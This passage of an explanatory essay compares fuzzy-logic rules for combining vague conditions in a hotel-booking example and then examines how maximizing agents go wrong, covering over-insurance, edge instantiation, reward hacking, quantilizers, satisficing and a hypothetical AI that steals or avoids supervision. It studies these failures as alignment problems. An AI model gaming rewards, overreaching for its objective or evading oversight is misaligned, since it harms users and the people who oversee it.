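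In *Refinements of the maximin approach to decision-making in fuzzy environment*, Didier Dubois, Hélène Fargier and Henri Prade proposed two refinements that stay closer to the minimum. One, which Dubois and Fortemps call discrimin, ignores every condition that two options satisfy to the same degree and compares the lowest degrees that remain. In Edgington's example, the two balls are equally small, so discrimin ignores "small" and compares their degrees of redness, 1 and 0.5. The clearly red ball is therefore chosen.

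The other refinement, leximin, sorts each option's degrees from lowest to highest and compares the lists place by place until they differ. *Finding Leximin-Optimal Solutions using Constraint Programming* contains a worked comparison, whose numbers become degrees if we divide them by ten. One option has degrees of 0.4, 1, 0.3 and 0.5 on four conditions, and the other has 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6. In order, these are

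- 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 1;
- 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6.

The lists first differ in the third place, where 0.6 beats 0.5, so the option with the two 0.6s wins. The options tie under discrimin because only the condition on which both have 0.4 drops out, and the lowest remaining degree is 0.3 for each.

This extra power makes leximin sensitive to repeated conditions. Suppose one hotel is quiet to degree 0.5 and close to degree 0.9, and another is quiet to 0.8 and close to 0.5. Leximin ranks the closer hotel higher, because the sorted lists are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, 0.8. If the traveller mentions quiet twice, the lists become 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, 0.8, 0.8, and the quieter hotel ranks higher. The plain minimum and discrimin treat the hotels as equal in both cases.

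Neither refinement changes the result for A, B and C, because both matter only when the lowest degrees are equal. A hotel with degrees of 0.70 and 0.70 still beats one with 0.69 and 1.00. If degrees can take any value from 0 to 1, no assignment of a single real number to each option reproduces the leximin order. An agent that uses leximin therefore has no overall degree to maximize, or to average when outcomes are uncertain.

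The drowning effect also interferes with planning in stages. Dynamic programming relies on the principle that after any stage of a best plan, the rest of the plan is the best way to continue. Suppose a journey starts with a bus ride that is comfortable only to degree 0.5, followed by a choice between trains that are comfortable to degrees 0.6 and 0.9. Both journeys have a minimum of 0.5, so a "best" plan may include the worse train. According to *Selecting preferred solutions in the minimax approach to dynamic programming problems*, refined comparisons such as leximin and discrimin are compatible with the principle. The paper also extends them to lists of unequal length, so a planner can compare journeys with different numbers of stages.

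### The product and long lists

The product changes with the degree of every condition as long as none has degree 0, so it avoids drowning. But every shortfall, however small, lowers the overall degree. A hotel that meets twenty conditions to degree 0.9 each gets 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12.

The hotel's low product, about 0.12, doesn't affect its ranking against other hotels judged on the same twenty conditions, because taking the twentieth root of every product would give this hotel 0.9 and leave the order unchanged. But the low product does matter when the assistant compares it with something else, such as a minimum score. An assistant told to book nothing below 0.5 would reject the hotel. If it maximized the expected product, it would also prefer to this hotel a gamble with a 13% chance of a perfect hotel and an 87% chance of one that failed completely.

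The figure 0.12 may be correct as a degree of truth for "this hotel meets every condition", but it is far too low as a measure of how pleased the traveller would be, since she asked for twenty things and very nearly got them all. The degree of truth is low because small shortfalls add up. If the standards for twenty words vary independently and each word applies on 90% of the sharpenings, all twenty apply on only 12% of them. Shortfalls add up in the same way in the paradox of the preface and in a lottery that Iacona and Iaquinto discuss, where each of 1,000 tickets is very likely to lose but it isn't rational to accept that they all will.

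The lottery also shows that assuming independence can give the wrong probability. Multiplying the tickets' chances of losing gives about 0.37, the same as for the thousand sorites steps, but if exactly one ticket wins, the probability that they all lose is 0.

Using the twentieth root as the overall degree would fix the problem with long lists, but it would make a near-total failure on one condition look minor. A hotel with nineteen degrees of 1 and one of 0.01 would get 0.79, which is badly misleading if the 0.01 is for step-free access and the guest uses a wheelchair.

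### Averages, weights and partial compensation

If the degrees are averaged, fully meeting one condition can make up for completely failing another. A silent hotel five kilometres away has a degree of 1 for quietness and 0 for closeness, so it averages 0.5, the same as a hotel that is borderline on both. With five conditions, a hotel can fail one entirely and still average 0.8.

The average also depends on how finely the instruction divides its conditions. Suppose the traveller says she wants a hotel that is quiet, close to the station for her arrival and close to the station for her departure. The distance is the same in both directions, so closeness now counts twice. A's average is still 0.70, but B's is now 0.733 and C's is 0.713, so B replaces C as the best hotel. B also becomes the best under the Łukasiewicz rule. The hotel with the highest product stays the same when closeness counts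 twice, but when it counts four times, A has the highest product. Only the minimum gives each hotel the same overall degree however many times a condition is repeated.

Weights can solve double counting, since two versions of the same condition can share one weight, but somebody has to choose the weights. If quietness has weight *w* and closeness has weight 1 − *w*, hotel A has the highest weighted average when *w* is below 0.2, B when *w* is between 0.2 and about 0.44, and C when *w* is higher. The instruction "quiet hotel close to the station" gives no information about *w*.

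In 1988, Ronald Yager proposed ordered weighted averages, which attach weights to positions in the sorted list of degrees instead of to conditions. For example, the lowest degree might have a weight of 0.7, whichever condition it belongs to. Putting all the weight on the lowest degree gives the minimum, and equal weights give the ordinary average. Of the three hotels, C wins if the lowest degree's weight is below about 0.56, B wins from there to 0.8, and A wins above 0.8. A designer can choose how cautious the rule should be without saying that quietness matters more than closeness, but still has to choose a number for the weight.

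Hans-Jürgen Zimmermann and Peter Zysno, who were trying to match people's own ratings, had proposed a partly compensating rule in 1980. For two conditions with degrees *a* and *b*, it is

overall degree = (*ab*)^(1 − γ) × (1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))^γ,

where γ (gamma) runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the rule is the product. At 1 it is a version of "or", on which a hotel does well if it has either feature. For values in between, a strong feature makes up for part of a weak one, but a degree of 0 on either condition still gives an overall degree of 0. B wins if γ is below about 0.42 and C wins if it is higher.

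Another compromise is softmin, which gives more weight to lower degrees without ignoring the others. In one version, a degree *a* has a weight proportional to *e*^(−*ka*), so a larger *k* puts more weight on the lowest degree. Hotel C ranks first when *k* is 0, B when it is 2 and A when it is 10. One defect of this version is that improving a hotel can lower its overall degree. At *k* = 10, raising B's quietness from 0.75 to 0.90 lowers its overall degree from about 0.677 to 0.669, because the higher quietness degree has so little weight that it hardly raises the average.

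### Conditions that must not be traded

A traveller who uses a wheelchair may refuse to trade step-free access for anything else, however quiet the hotel is. The minimum and the product both give an overall degree of 0 to a hotel that completely fails this condition, but they also give 0 to one that completely fails a condition she would happily trade.

An assistant could instead set a minimum degree for each essential condition, reject any hotel that falls below it, and rank the rest by an average. This works well for a condition with a natural cutoff, such as whether a wheelchair fits through the door. For a vague condition, it brings back the arbitrary cutoff that degrees were supposed to remove. If a hotel 700 metres away counts as "close" to degree 0.6, a minimum of 0.6 accepts that hotel but rejects one at 701 metres.

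Ranking options by the essential condition and using the others only to break ties requires no cutoff, but it is usually too strict. If safety comes first and degrees can differ by tiny amounts, a hotel that is safer by 0.001 is chosen even if it is dirty, noisy and miles from the station.

A gentler approach limits how far each condition can lower the combined degree. Dubois and Fortemps describe priority this way, with a higher-priority condition having a stronger veto. If closeness has a floor of 0.6, for instance, the assistant counts any lower degree of closeness as 0.6 when it takes the minimum. A hotel at the far end of town then can't score below 0.6 because of its location alone, but noise can still lower its score to 0. The traveller didn't specify this floor either.

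### Is 0.65 close as good as 0.65 quiet?

The results calculated so far depend on two assumptions, that a degree of 0.65 means the same thing for both conditions and that a difference of 0.05 matters equally everywhere on the scale.

Suppose someone rescales the degrees for both words so that 0.70 becomes 0.80 and 0.65 becomes 0.68, while 0.57, 0.90 and 1 stay the same. The degrees keep their order, and the clear cases are still clear.

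| Hotel | Quiet | Close | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | **0.80** | **0.64** | **0.60** | **0.80** |
| B | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.612 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.785 |

Under all four rules, A is now the best hotel, although the hotels' locations and the traffic noise haven't changed. It would be hard to find a fact about English that favoured the old numbers over the new ones. If degrees have only ordinal meaning, as Keefe's argument about measurement suggests they might, the product and the average don't determine which hotel is best.

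The minimum is much safer in this respect. It picks A in both tables, and would still do so after any other stretching that preserved the order and treated both words alike. Dubois and Fortemps note that the minimum can be used with merely ordinal preferences, but they call the requirement that all the conditions share one scale a strong assumption. If the assistant replaces the degrees for "close" with their square roots and leaves "quiet" alone, the degrees for "close" become 0.84, 0.81 and 0.75. The minimum is then 0.70 for A, 0.81 for B and 0.75 for C, so B wins.

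To rule out such changes, something has to connect the two scales. A measure over sharpenings could do this in principle, because a degree of 0.65 would mean that either word applies on 65% of the admissible ways of drawing its line. But we would still need a principled way to weight the sharpenings. The traveller's preferences could also connect the scales, for example if she would accept an extra 100 metres for a certain reduction in noise. The numbers would then reflect how much she values each feature as well as how well the words apply.

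The same problem arises with much larger stakes. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, considers AI systems that have to weigh aims such as total wellbeing, average wellbeing and the avoidance of suffering. People could set a fixed exchange rate between these aims, use a more complicated formula or combine them with softmin, but Eckersley argues that all of these contain a version of the exchange-rate problem. The paper instead suggests letting a system leave some options unranked, or giving it probabilities for which is better. A system facing unranked options could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or search for a clearly better option, among other things, though Eckersley doesn't think any of these is ideal. For a hotel booking, however, asking the traveller is easy.

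### Chances before or after combining

When outcomes are uncertain, the assistant can combine the conditions' degrees within each possible outcome and then take the probability-weighted average of the results. It can also take the probability-weighted average of each condition's degree first and then combine those averages. These two procedures can give very different answers.

Suppose an offer assigns the guest by lottery, with equal odds, to either a silent hotel at the airport or a very noisy one next to the station. Each hotel gives her exactly one of the two things she wants, so the minimum is 0 in both outcomes and the expected minimum is 0. But the expected degrees of quiet and closeness are both 0.5, so the minimum of the expected degrees is 0.5. If the degrees are multiplied instead, the expected product is 0, while the product of the expected degrees is 0.25.

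For this instruction, combining the degrees first is clearly right. The traveller asked for a hotel that is quiet and close, and she is certain not to get one. The two expected degrees of 0.5 don't show this because each covers only one feature.

Another lottery gives an even chance of a hotel that is perfectly quiet and next to the station, or one that is noisy and out of town. Its expected degrees of quietness and closeness to the station are also 0.5 each. An assistant that averages the degrees for each condition before combining them must therefore treat the two lotteries as equally good, whatever combining rule it uses, even though only this one gives the traveller any chance of a hotel that meets both conditions.

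With an ordinary or weighted average, the order of the steps makes no difference, so an agent can keep one running expectation for each condition and combine them at the end, which can be convenient. But the average gives both lotteries 0.5. Any rule that makes the order irrelevant and gives 0 to every outcome that completely fails a condition must also give 0 to a perfect hotel.

The other order may be appropriate when the conditions concern different people. If two children want the same window seat and a parent asks for a fair arrangement, tossing a coin gives each child an even chance. Many people would consider that fairer than giving the seat to one child without a toss. But one child misses out either way, so looking only at the worst-off child in each outcome wouldn't show any difference between the two arrangements.

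### Numerical scores for temporal logic

Engineers face the same choice when they write requirements for machines such as robots and drones. They often use signal temporal logic, a language with precise versions of words like "always", "eventually" and "until" for describing measurements that change over time. Around 2010, Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas, and separately Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler, developed numerical scores for these requirements. A score is positive if the machine met the requirement and negative if it didn't, and its size shows by how much. The scores are margins in the units of whatever is measured rather than degrees from 0 to 1, but requirements joined by "and" still get the lowest score among them, and an "always" requirement gets the lowest score over time.

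Suppose a cleaning robot must always stay below 50 decibels during a ten-minute job. If it makes 55 decibels in every minute, its score is −5. If a designer quietens it to 40 decibels in nine of the ten minutes, the score is still −5 because it depends only on the loudest minute, which is still at 55 decibels. This is the drowning effect again, with minutes in place of conditions. It hinders any program that searches for better behaviour by making small changes and checking whether the score improves.

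A plain average over the ten minutes would reflect the improvement, but a positive score would no longer mean that the robot had followed the rule. The improved robot still breaks the rule, yet its nine margins of +10 and one of −5 average +8.5. In 2019, Noushin Mehdipour, Cristian-Ioan Vasile and Calin Belta suggested a score that avoids this problem. When a machine violates any part of a requirement, the score counts each satisfied part as 0 before averaging. When the machine satisfies every part, the score is a kind of geometric mean. Leaving aside a rescaling of the margins, the robot's score would rise from −5 to −0.5, which reflects its progress but is still negative.

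Averaging the violations can still hide a severe one. A robot that is quiet for nine minutes and makes 100 decibels in the tenth has one violation of −50, which averages to −5, the same as a robot that makes a steady 55. The difference would probably matter to someone asleep in the next room. If a requirement covers both noise and distance, decibels and metres must also be made comparable before any of these rules can combine them. Engineers usually divide each margin by some standard range, and the choice of range then acts as a weight.

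### Do instructions specify a rule?

If a rule must give 1 overall to an action with degree 1 on every condition, and 0 to an action with degree 0 on every condition, then each of the four basic rules is the only one that meets a particular further requirement.

| Requirement | Rule |
|---|---|
| repeating a condition never matters, and the rule is a t-norm | minimum |
| halving the degree of any one condition halves the overall degree | product |
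| each loss of 0.1 on any condition costs 0.1 overall, until the total reaches 0 | Łukasiewicz |
| averaging over chances before or after combining makes no difference | an average, equal or weighted |

These requirements are attractive in different situations, but they can't all hold at once. For example, if repetition doesn't matter, then "quiet and quiet" has degree 0.8 when "quiet" does. If halving the degree of one condition also halved the total, halving both would reduce the total to 0.2. But the room would then be quiet to degree 0.4, so the total should be 0.4 if repetition doesn't matter.

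Some instructions contain enough information to choose a rule. "Heat the house and judge the result by the coldest room" calls for the minimum. A public tender may allocate 60% of the points to price and 40% to quality, which calls for a weighted average, though it must also specify how bidders earn points for quality. Everyday phrases such as "above all, quiet" or "preferably close" indicate which condition matters more but not by how much, and "a quiet hotel close to the station" indicates neither.

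Without a rule, the assistant can still eliminate any hotel that is worse than another on both counts. A fourth hotel that was quiet to degree 0.65 and close to degree 0.60, for example, would be worse than A on both. The traveller can choose among A, B and C better than any formula could. The assistant could tell her that A gets some noise at night, and that C is silent but 130 metres farther from the station. She can decide whether the extra walk is worth it without knowing any of the degrees.

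## What would an agent that maximizes degree of satisfaction choose?

If the traveller doesn't answer, the assistant has to choose a hotel itself. Suppose every outcome has a single agreed degree of satisfaction, and the assistant always takes the action with the highest expected degree. Its behaviour depends heavily on how much it knows, so the easiest case to start with is an assistant that knows everything relevant.

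### Saturation

Three hotels have rooms available: one 40 metres from the station for £400, one at 150 metres for £120, and one at 280 metres for £90. All are within 300 metres, so the hotel function gives each a degree close to 1. An assistant that maximizes the degree has no reason to prefer any of the three, and if it gave price even the slightest weight, it would book the cheapest. An assistant that minimizes distance books the room at 40 metres. If another becomes available at 35 metres for £900, it cancels and books that one.

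The difference is greater when the underlying measure has no natural limit. Distance can't fall below 0, but an agent told to "bring plenty of firewood" can always bring more. If "plenty" reaches degree 1 at two cubic metres, an agent that maximizes the degree can stop there, while one that maximizes the amount of wood has a reason to keep gathering more, even if it has to cut down an orchard.

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, proposes deliberately building this kind of levelling-off into AI systems by training them to value each extra dollar less than the last. The value of *w* dollars would be 1 − *e*^(−*αw*), which rises towards 1 without reaching it. With *α* at 0.01, a 51% chance of $394 is worth just over 0.50, while a 50% chance of any sum, even everything in the universe, is worth less than 0.50. A system with bad goals would then rather work for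 modest wages than gamble on seizing power.

The curve can also level off too early. Suppose the system could instead steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. At *α* = 0.01 the theft is worth 0.09, so the system prefers the wages. At *α* = 0.1 the theft is worth 0.63 and the wages 0.51, so it steals. Because larger gains now add little value, the system can put a lot of weight on making a small gain certain.

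### Filling a cauldron

In Disney's version of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it carries on until the workshop floods. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the story to show what can go wrong with an apparently modest goal. In his talk slides, *AI Alignment*, he gives a robot an objective worth 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the objective more modest by counting the cauldron as full at 90% and considering only its state before one o'clock.

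The broomstick keeps fetching water after the cauldron seems full, even though no outcome is worth more than 1. It maximizes expected value, and it can't be completely certain that the cauldron is full, because its camera may be faulty or its memory corrupt. After every bucket, another would make a full cauldron very slightly more probable, and nothing in the objective counts against fetching it.

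The same thing can happen with hotel bookings. Suppose a room next to the station has a 99% chance of still being available when the traveller arrives, and otherwise she'll end up at the airport. The expected degree of closeness is 0.99. If a backup room at another nearby hotel would be available in nine out of ten cases where the first room is gone, booking it raises the expected degree to 0.999. A second backup of the same kind raises it to 0.9999. If being close is worth £200 to the traveller, the first backup is worth £1.80 and the second 18 pence. An assistant that considers only closeness will buy both, even at £100 each.

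A small penalty for effort would stop this. If the penalty is 0.001 per booking, on the same scale as the degrees, the first backup is worth making because it adds 0.009, but the second isn't because it adds only 0.0009. Any fixed penalty eventually stops the agent, because the backups together can't add more than 0.01. A penalty needn't stop the agent that maximizes firewood. If each load adds 1 and the penalty is 0.001 per load, the thousandth load is as worthwhile as the first. So an agent with a bounded objective can still over-insure, but a penalty for effort stops it more easily.

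However, the penalty has to cover the right things. In *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, Soares compares the broomstick's objective with a fuller list of what a person in Mickey's place would care about. A full cauldron is still worth 1, but a flooded workshop is worth −10 and a death −1,000,000, and the list ends with "and a whole lot more". These additions are silent conditions, things that the person giving the instruction cares about but doesn't mention. A penalty per bucket protects the workshop only if flooding it takes many buckets. An agent that found a way to flood it with a single bucket would be penalized very little.

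An agent that maximizes the expected degree of satisfaction will sacrifice a silent condition for any increase in that degree, however small. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the observation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values. If several actions tie at exactly 1, maximization doesn't favor any of them, so chance determines whether the silent conditions are met. But exact ties are rare when there is any uncertainty.

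The argument applies to agents that act on arbitrarily small differences in probability. Today's AI assistants can book a room without accumulating backups. But nobody built them to maximize an explicit expected degree of satisfaction, so their behavior is weak evidence about what an agent built that way would do.

### The optimizer's curse

An assistant usually has to estimate degrees, and if it picks the action with the highest estimate, that estimate is likely to be too high. Suppose 100 actions would all satisfy an instruction to degree 0.7. The assistant's estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 0.1, so about two-thirds of them fall between 0.6 and 0.8. The highest estimate will typically be about 0.95, or two and a half standard deviations too high, so the assistant will expect almost complete satisfaction from an action that satisfies the instruction only to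 degree 0.7.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*. They showed that a decision maker who takes value estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and with thirty, by about 2.

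The curse weakens when some options are better than others. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which replaced some faulty simulation results, gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. If the true degrees are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, with errors of 0.1 as before, the average disappointment is 0.054 and the assistant picks the best option 73% of the time. If the true degrees are 0.2 apart, the average disappointment falls to 0.021 and the assistant picks the best option 92% of the time.

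If all the estimates are equally reliable, choosing the highest is still the best policy, though the assistant will overestimate how well it will do. When some estimates are much less reliable than others, the assistant can choose a worse option. In a comment on the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a reader describes ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labeled accurately. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. When the reader generated nine such labels, the highest was 60, so anyone who trusted the labels would have passed over the box with 50 coins.

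Unusual actions are like the badly labelled boxes, because the assistant has little experience of them. Suppose ninety ordinary hotels each satisfy the instruction to degree 0.7, and the assistant's estimates for them err by only 0.02. Ten odd alternatives, such as a cabin on a moored boat, each satisfy it to degree 0.5, but the estimates for them err by 0.2. About two-thirds of the time, an odd alternative will have the highest estimate. With a hundred odd alternatives, this would almost always happen, so searching more widely can make the result worse.

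Smith and Winkler recommend correcting estimates before comparing them, by averaging each with the value one would have expected beforehand and giving unreliable estimates less weight. Suppose past bookings satisfied the instruction to an average degree of 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1. An estimate of 0.9 for the boat, with its error of 0.2, falls to 0.66. An estimate of 0.75 for an ordinary hotel, with its error of 0.02, falls only to 0.74, so the agent would choose the hotel.

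This is the right correction if the assistant knows how large its errors are and what to expect beforehand. Several readers of the blog post asked where those expectations should come from. The size of the errors is also hardest to judge for unusual actions, which most need correcting. The ceiling at 1 helps a little because it limits how far an estimate can overshoot, but a bad action with an estimate of 1 is still chosen over a good one with an estimate of 0.95.

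### Edge instantiation and conservative concepts

The membership function can also be wrong about unusual cases. Someone who draws a curve for "close" by thinking about ordinary hotels may never consider a sleeping car parked at the platform. Its distance from the station is 0, so it is "close" to degree 1, and whoever defined "hotel" may not have thought to exclude it. *Fundamentally Fuzzy Concepts Can't Have Crisp Definitions*, a short essay, warns against assuming that a definition works everywhere because it works perfectly in one setting.

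Arbital uses the term "edge instantiation" for the tendency of a maximizer to end up with such cases. Its main example is an early proposal to train AI systems to make people smile. Yudkowsky objected that the largest possible number of smiles would consist of tiny molecular smiley faces. The problem goes beyond the ambiguity of "smile". An agent that picked at random from everything that fits the word might occasionally pick something strange, but a maximizer systematically picks strange cases because they score highest. The number of smiles has no upper limit, so a degree of satisfaction that reached its maximum at a roomful of smiling people would remove the incentive to keep increasing that number.

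Keeping every number between 0 and 1 isn't enough on its own, as an example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows. A program has three possible answers to a question. Its reward is 0.6 times an answer's true acceptability plus 0.4 times a misleading score, perhaps for sounding confident:

| Answer | How often the program normally gives it | True acceptability | Misleading score | Reward |
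|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| rare | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Checking the reward on typical answers would show that it correctly ranks the good answer above the mediocre one. But a maximizer always gives the rare answer, which is the worst of the three. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how AI systems exploit flawed rewards, likewise concludes that reshaping a reward can't withstand excessively aggressive optimization.

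*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a result about a very capable agent that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed approximation of what its designer wants. The designer's true objective takes values between −1 and 1. An untrained robot that moves at random falls over and does little harm, but a superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary objective may rearrange the world to suit that objective. Under the paper's conditions, the designer could prevent such a catastrophe only by supplying an impractically large amount of information about what she wants or by limiting the agent's capability. Limiting capability by the right amount also produces valuable outcomes.

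Their model allows outcomes to tie, so saturation alone doesn't stop the model from applying to an agent. But the model also assumes that an arbitrary objective leads to outcomes far worse than the status quo. That assumption is plausible for an agent that can take over a power grid, but much less plausible for one that can only book hotels.

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* suggests handling strange cases by learning narrower concepts. Suppose someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are examples of a concept she has in mind, and that 4, 14 and 28 are not. "All odd numbers" fits these examples, but so does "odd numbers from 3 to 19", which is nearly as simple and excludes numbers unlike those she approved. An assistant that had seen the traveller approve several ordinary hotels would likewise choose only buildings much like those. It would reject the sleeping car, but perhaps also a capsule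 hotel that she would have enjoyed.

The same idea applies to plans. If an assistant has to provide a burrito, buying ingredients and cooking them is more conservative than building one with nanomachines, and less likely to poison anyone. Arbital doesn't present this as a complete solution. A powerful enough search might still find something dangerous that counts as conservative.

### Accepting anything good enough

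Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means looking for an option that meets some standard instead of the best option. It matters whether the standard applies to outcomes or to actions.

*Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) represents Simon's standard as a value of 1 for outcomes above a threshold and 0 for the rest. An agent that maximizes the expectation of this value is maximizing the probability of passing the threshold, so it keeps buying backups like any other maximizer. With a threshold of 0.7, it would also make a new mistake by turning down a guaranteed degree of 0.69 for a 10% chance of 1 and a 90% chance of 0, because 0.69 falls short.

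Applying the standard to actions works better. Arbital's broomstick could accept any plan with an expected value of at least 0.95, carry it out and stop. More water wouldn't make the plan more acceptable. However, flooding the workshop also meets this threshold. If the agent considers plans in order of disk space, smallest first, and flooding comes first, it will flood the workshop. It might also build a second machine that maximizes, since that is also a reliable way to fill a cauldron.

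*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) uses the freedom that a threshold leaves to favour cautious behaviour. The user specifies a range of acceptable totals, such as ten apples or oranges in any mixture for at most €1 each. At every step, the agent chooses actions that keep the expected totals within that range. Usually many actions do, and the agent picks among them by separate safety criteria. The guarantee covers only averages, so the safety criteria have to rule out gambles such as a coin toss between no fruit and twenty pieces, which would also count as ten.

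Someone still has to set the threshold. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) sets one from data. Its method makes a language model's answers as helpful as possible while keeping them harmless enough. A scoring model rated answers for harmlessness from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged which ones were actually harmless. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, so the paper suggests −12 as a threshold. With a threshold on harmlessness, the method beat a leading rival by 22.3% in GPT-4's comparisons of helpfulness. The rival maximizes a weighted mixture of scores. But up to one in ten answers above −12 may be harmful, and whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. The method also still maximizes helpfulness, which puts the usual pressure on whatever the thresholds leave out.

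A threshold can also be too high. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies an agent that scores each action by how far its results are above or below the standard, multiplied by the share of past trials in which the agent chose that action. If one action exceeds the standard, choosing it repeatedly raises its score and the agent settles on it. If every action falls short, choosing an action lowers its score, so the agent keeps switching. Similarly, an assistant that insisted on a degree of 0.95 when the best available room in town reached only 0.7 could keep searching without ever choosing one.

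A degree of 0.7 doesn't by itself settle whether the assistant did what was asked. The hotel at 600 metres may be good enough at 0.7, even though the leaking hull wasn't good enough at 0.9. If an instruction is either satisfied or not, the assistant has to find out where the traveller's own threshold lies.

A threshold also determines when an agent has to explain itself. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) distinguishes a failed or poor result, which calls for an explanation, from one that could have been better. If the threshold is 0.6, an assistant hasn't failed when it makes a booking that satisfies the instruction to degree 0.7, even if it could have reached 0.9. The paper adds that when a task has several criteria, such as safety and timeliness, the agent has to decide how to combine them and how to weight them when they conflict.

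### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a different way to restrain an agent, called quantilization. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the bookings that human travel agents would make. It ranks these by expected value and picks one at random from the best fraction *q*, in proportion to how common each one is. MIRI's summary of the proposal, *New paper* (2015), describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

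A simple argument limits the harm. No action is more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the ordinary distribution. If *D*(*a*) is the ordinary probability of action *a*, *Q*(*a*) the quantilizer's probability and *c*(*a*) the action's hidden cost, which is never negative, then

expected cost = Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*) *c*(*a*).

So a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/*q* times that of an ordinary booking. Suppose one ordinary booking in 10,000 loses £10,000, an average loss of £1 per booking. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 then loses at most £10 on average, and one with *q* = 0.01 at most £100. A maximizer could lose £10,000 every time if the disastrous booking had the highest score.

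Applied to the program with three answers, a moderate *q* gives better results than either ordinary behaviour or maximizing:

| Way of choosing | Chance of the rare answer | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary behaviour (*q* = 1) | 2% | 0.74 |
| *q* = 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| *q* = 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| maximizing | 100% | 0.40 |

This method works well with degrees that saturate. If 30% of ordinary bookings satisfy "close" to degree 1, an assistant with *q* = 0.3 already gets a fully close booking every time. A smaller *q* would only weaken the guarantee about hidden harms.

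*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilizers offer the best guarantee when the part of the goal the instruction leaves out can make an action much worse than it looks but not much better. If it can make actions much better but only slightly worse, either maximizing or simply imitating the ordinary actions has a better guarantee. If it can make actions better or worse without limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

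Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a car in a valley had to reach a finish line but scored points for being far to the right, and a maximizing agent stayed on the right-hand hill. Quantilizers did better than maximizers at all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation at only one and did somewhat worse than it at the other two.

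Repeated choices weaken the bound quickly. If an agent quantilizes two successive choices separately with *q* = 0.1, a particular pair of actions can be 100 times as likely as under the distribution of ordinary actions, and a sequence of ten can be ten billion times as likely. The method also needs a suitable distribution to start from, which may not exist for tasks that no human has done. When discussing its own proposal, Forethought calls the training of a quantilizer an open problem.

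### Asking when the degree is middling

An assistant could also book hotels that are clearly close, reject those that clearly aren't, and ask the traveller about the rest. The boundaries of this middle group would be as arbitrary as any other threshold, but a mistake about them would lead only to an unnecessary question or a slightly worse room.

Maximizing the expected degree, however, gives the assistant no reason to ask. Suppose it can book a hotel at 800 metres, which counts as "close" to degree 0.5, or another that counts as close to degree 0.6. It knows both distances, so it has nothing to learn about the degrees, and it books the second hotel. It has a reason to ask only if it is uncertain about what the traveller wants. Suppose it thinks the hotel at 800 metres is equally likely to suit her perfectly (a value of 1) or not at all (a value of 0), while the other is worth 0.6 to her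 either way. Booking without asking has an expected value of at most 0.6. If it asks, she gets 1 half the time and 0.6 otherwise, for an average of 0.8, so the question is worth asking unless it bothers her by more than 0.2.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proves that a machine that can defer to a person who sometimes makes mistakes will avoid her supervision unless the machine is itself uncertain. A borderline case need not make the machine uncertain, since it can be sure that "close" applies to degree exactly 0.5.

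Asking the user only when the degree is middling also doesn't help with conditions the instruction leaves unstated. A broomstick that followed this policy would never mention the flood, because the cauldron is clearly full. Arbital's discussion of conservative plans suggests that the agent instead flag any unusual step and let the user check it before going ahead. An assistant that did this would ask the traveller about the sleeping car even though its degree is close to 1.

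## Do people's graded judgments measure degrees of satisfaction?

The figures of 300 and 1,300 metres in the hotel membership function were stipulated, but a designer could instead set them by asking many people how well "close" fits hotels at various distances. Psychologists have asked similar questions since the 1970s, and people do give graded answers. But they also give graded answers about words with sharp boundaries, so a smooth curve doesn't show that their answers measure degrees of truth.

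### Curves for single words

In 1976, Harry Hersh and Alfonso Caramazza showed people squares of different sizes and asked whether phrases such as "large", "very large" and "not large" applied to them. Each answer was yes or no, but the share of people who accepted "large" rose gradually with the size of the square. The share who accepted "not large" fell correspondingly, roughly following the rule 1 − *a*. When Hersh and Caramazza analysed each person's answers separately in a second experiment, they got similar curves.

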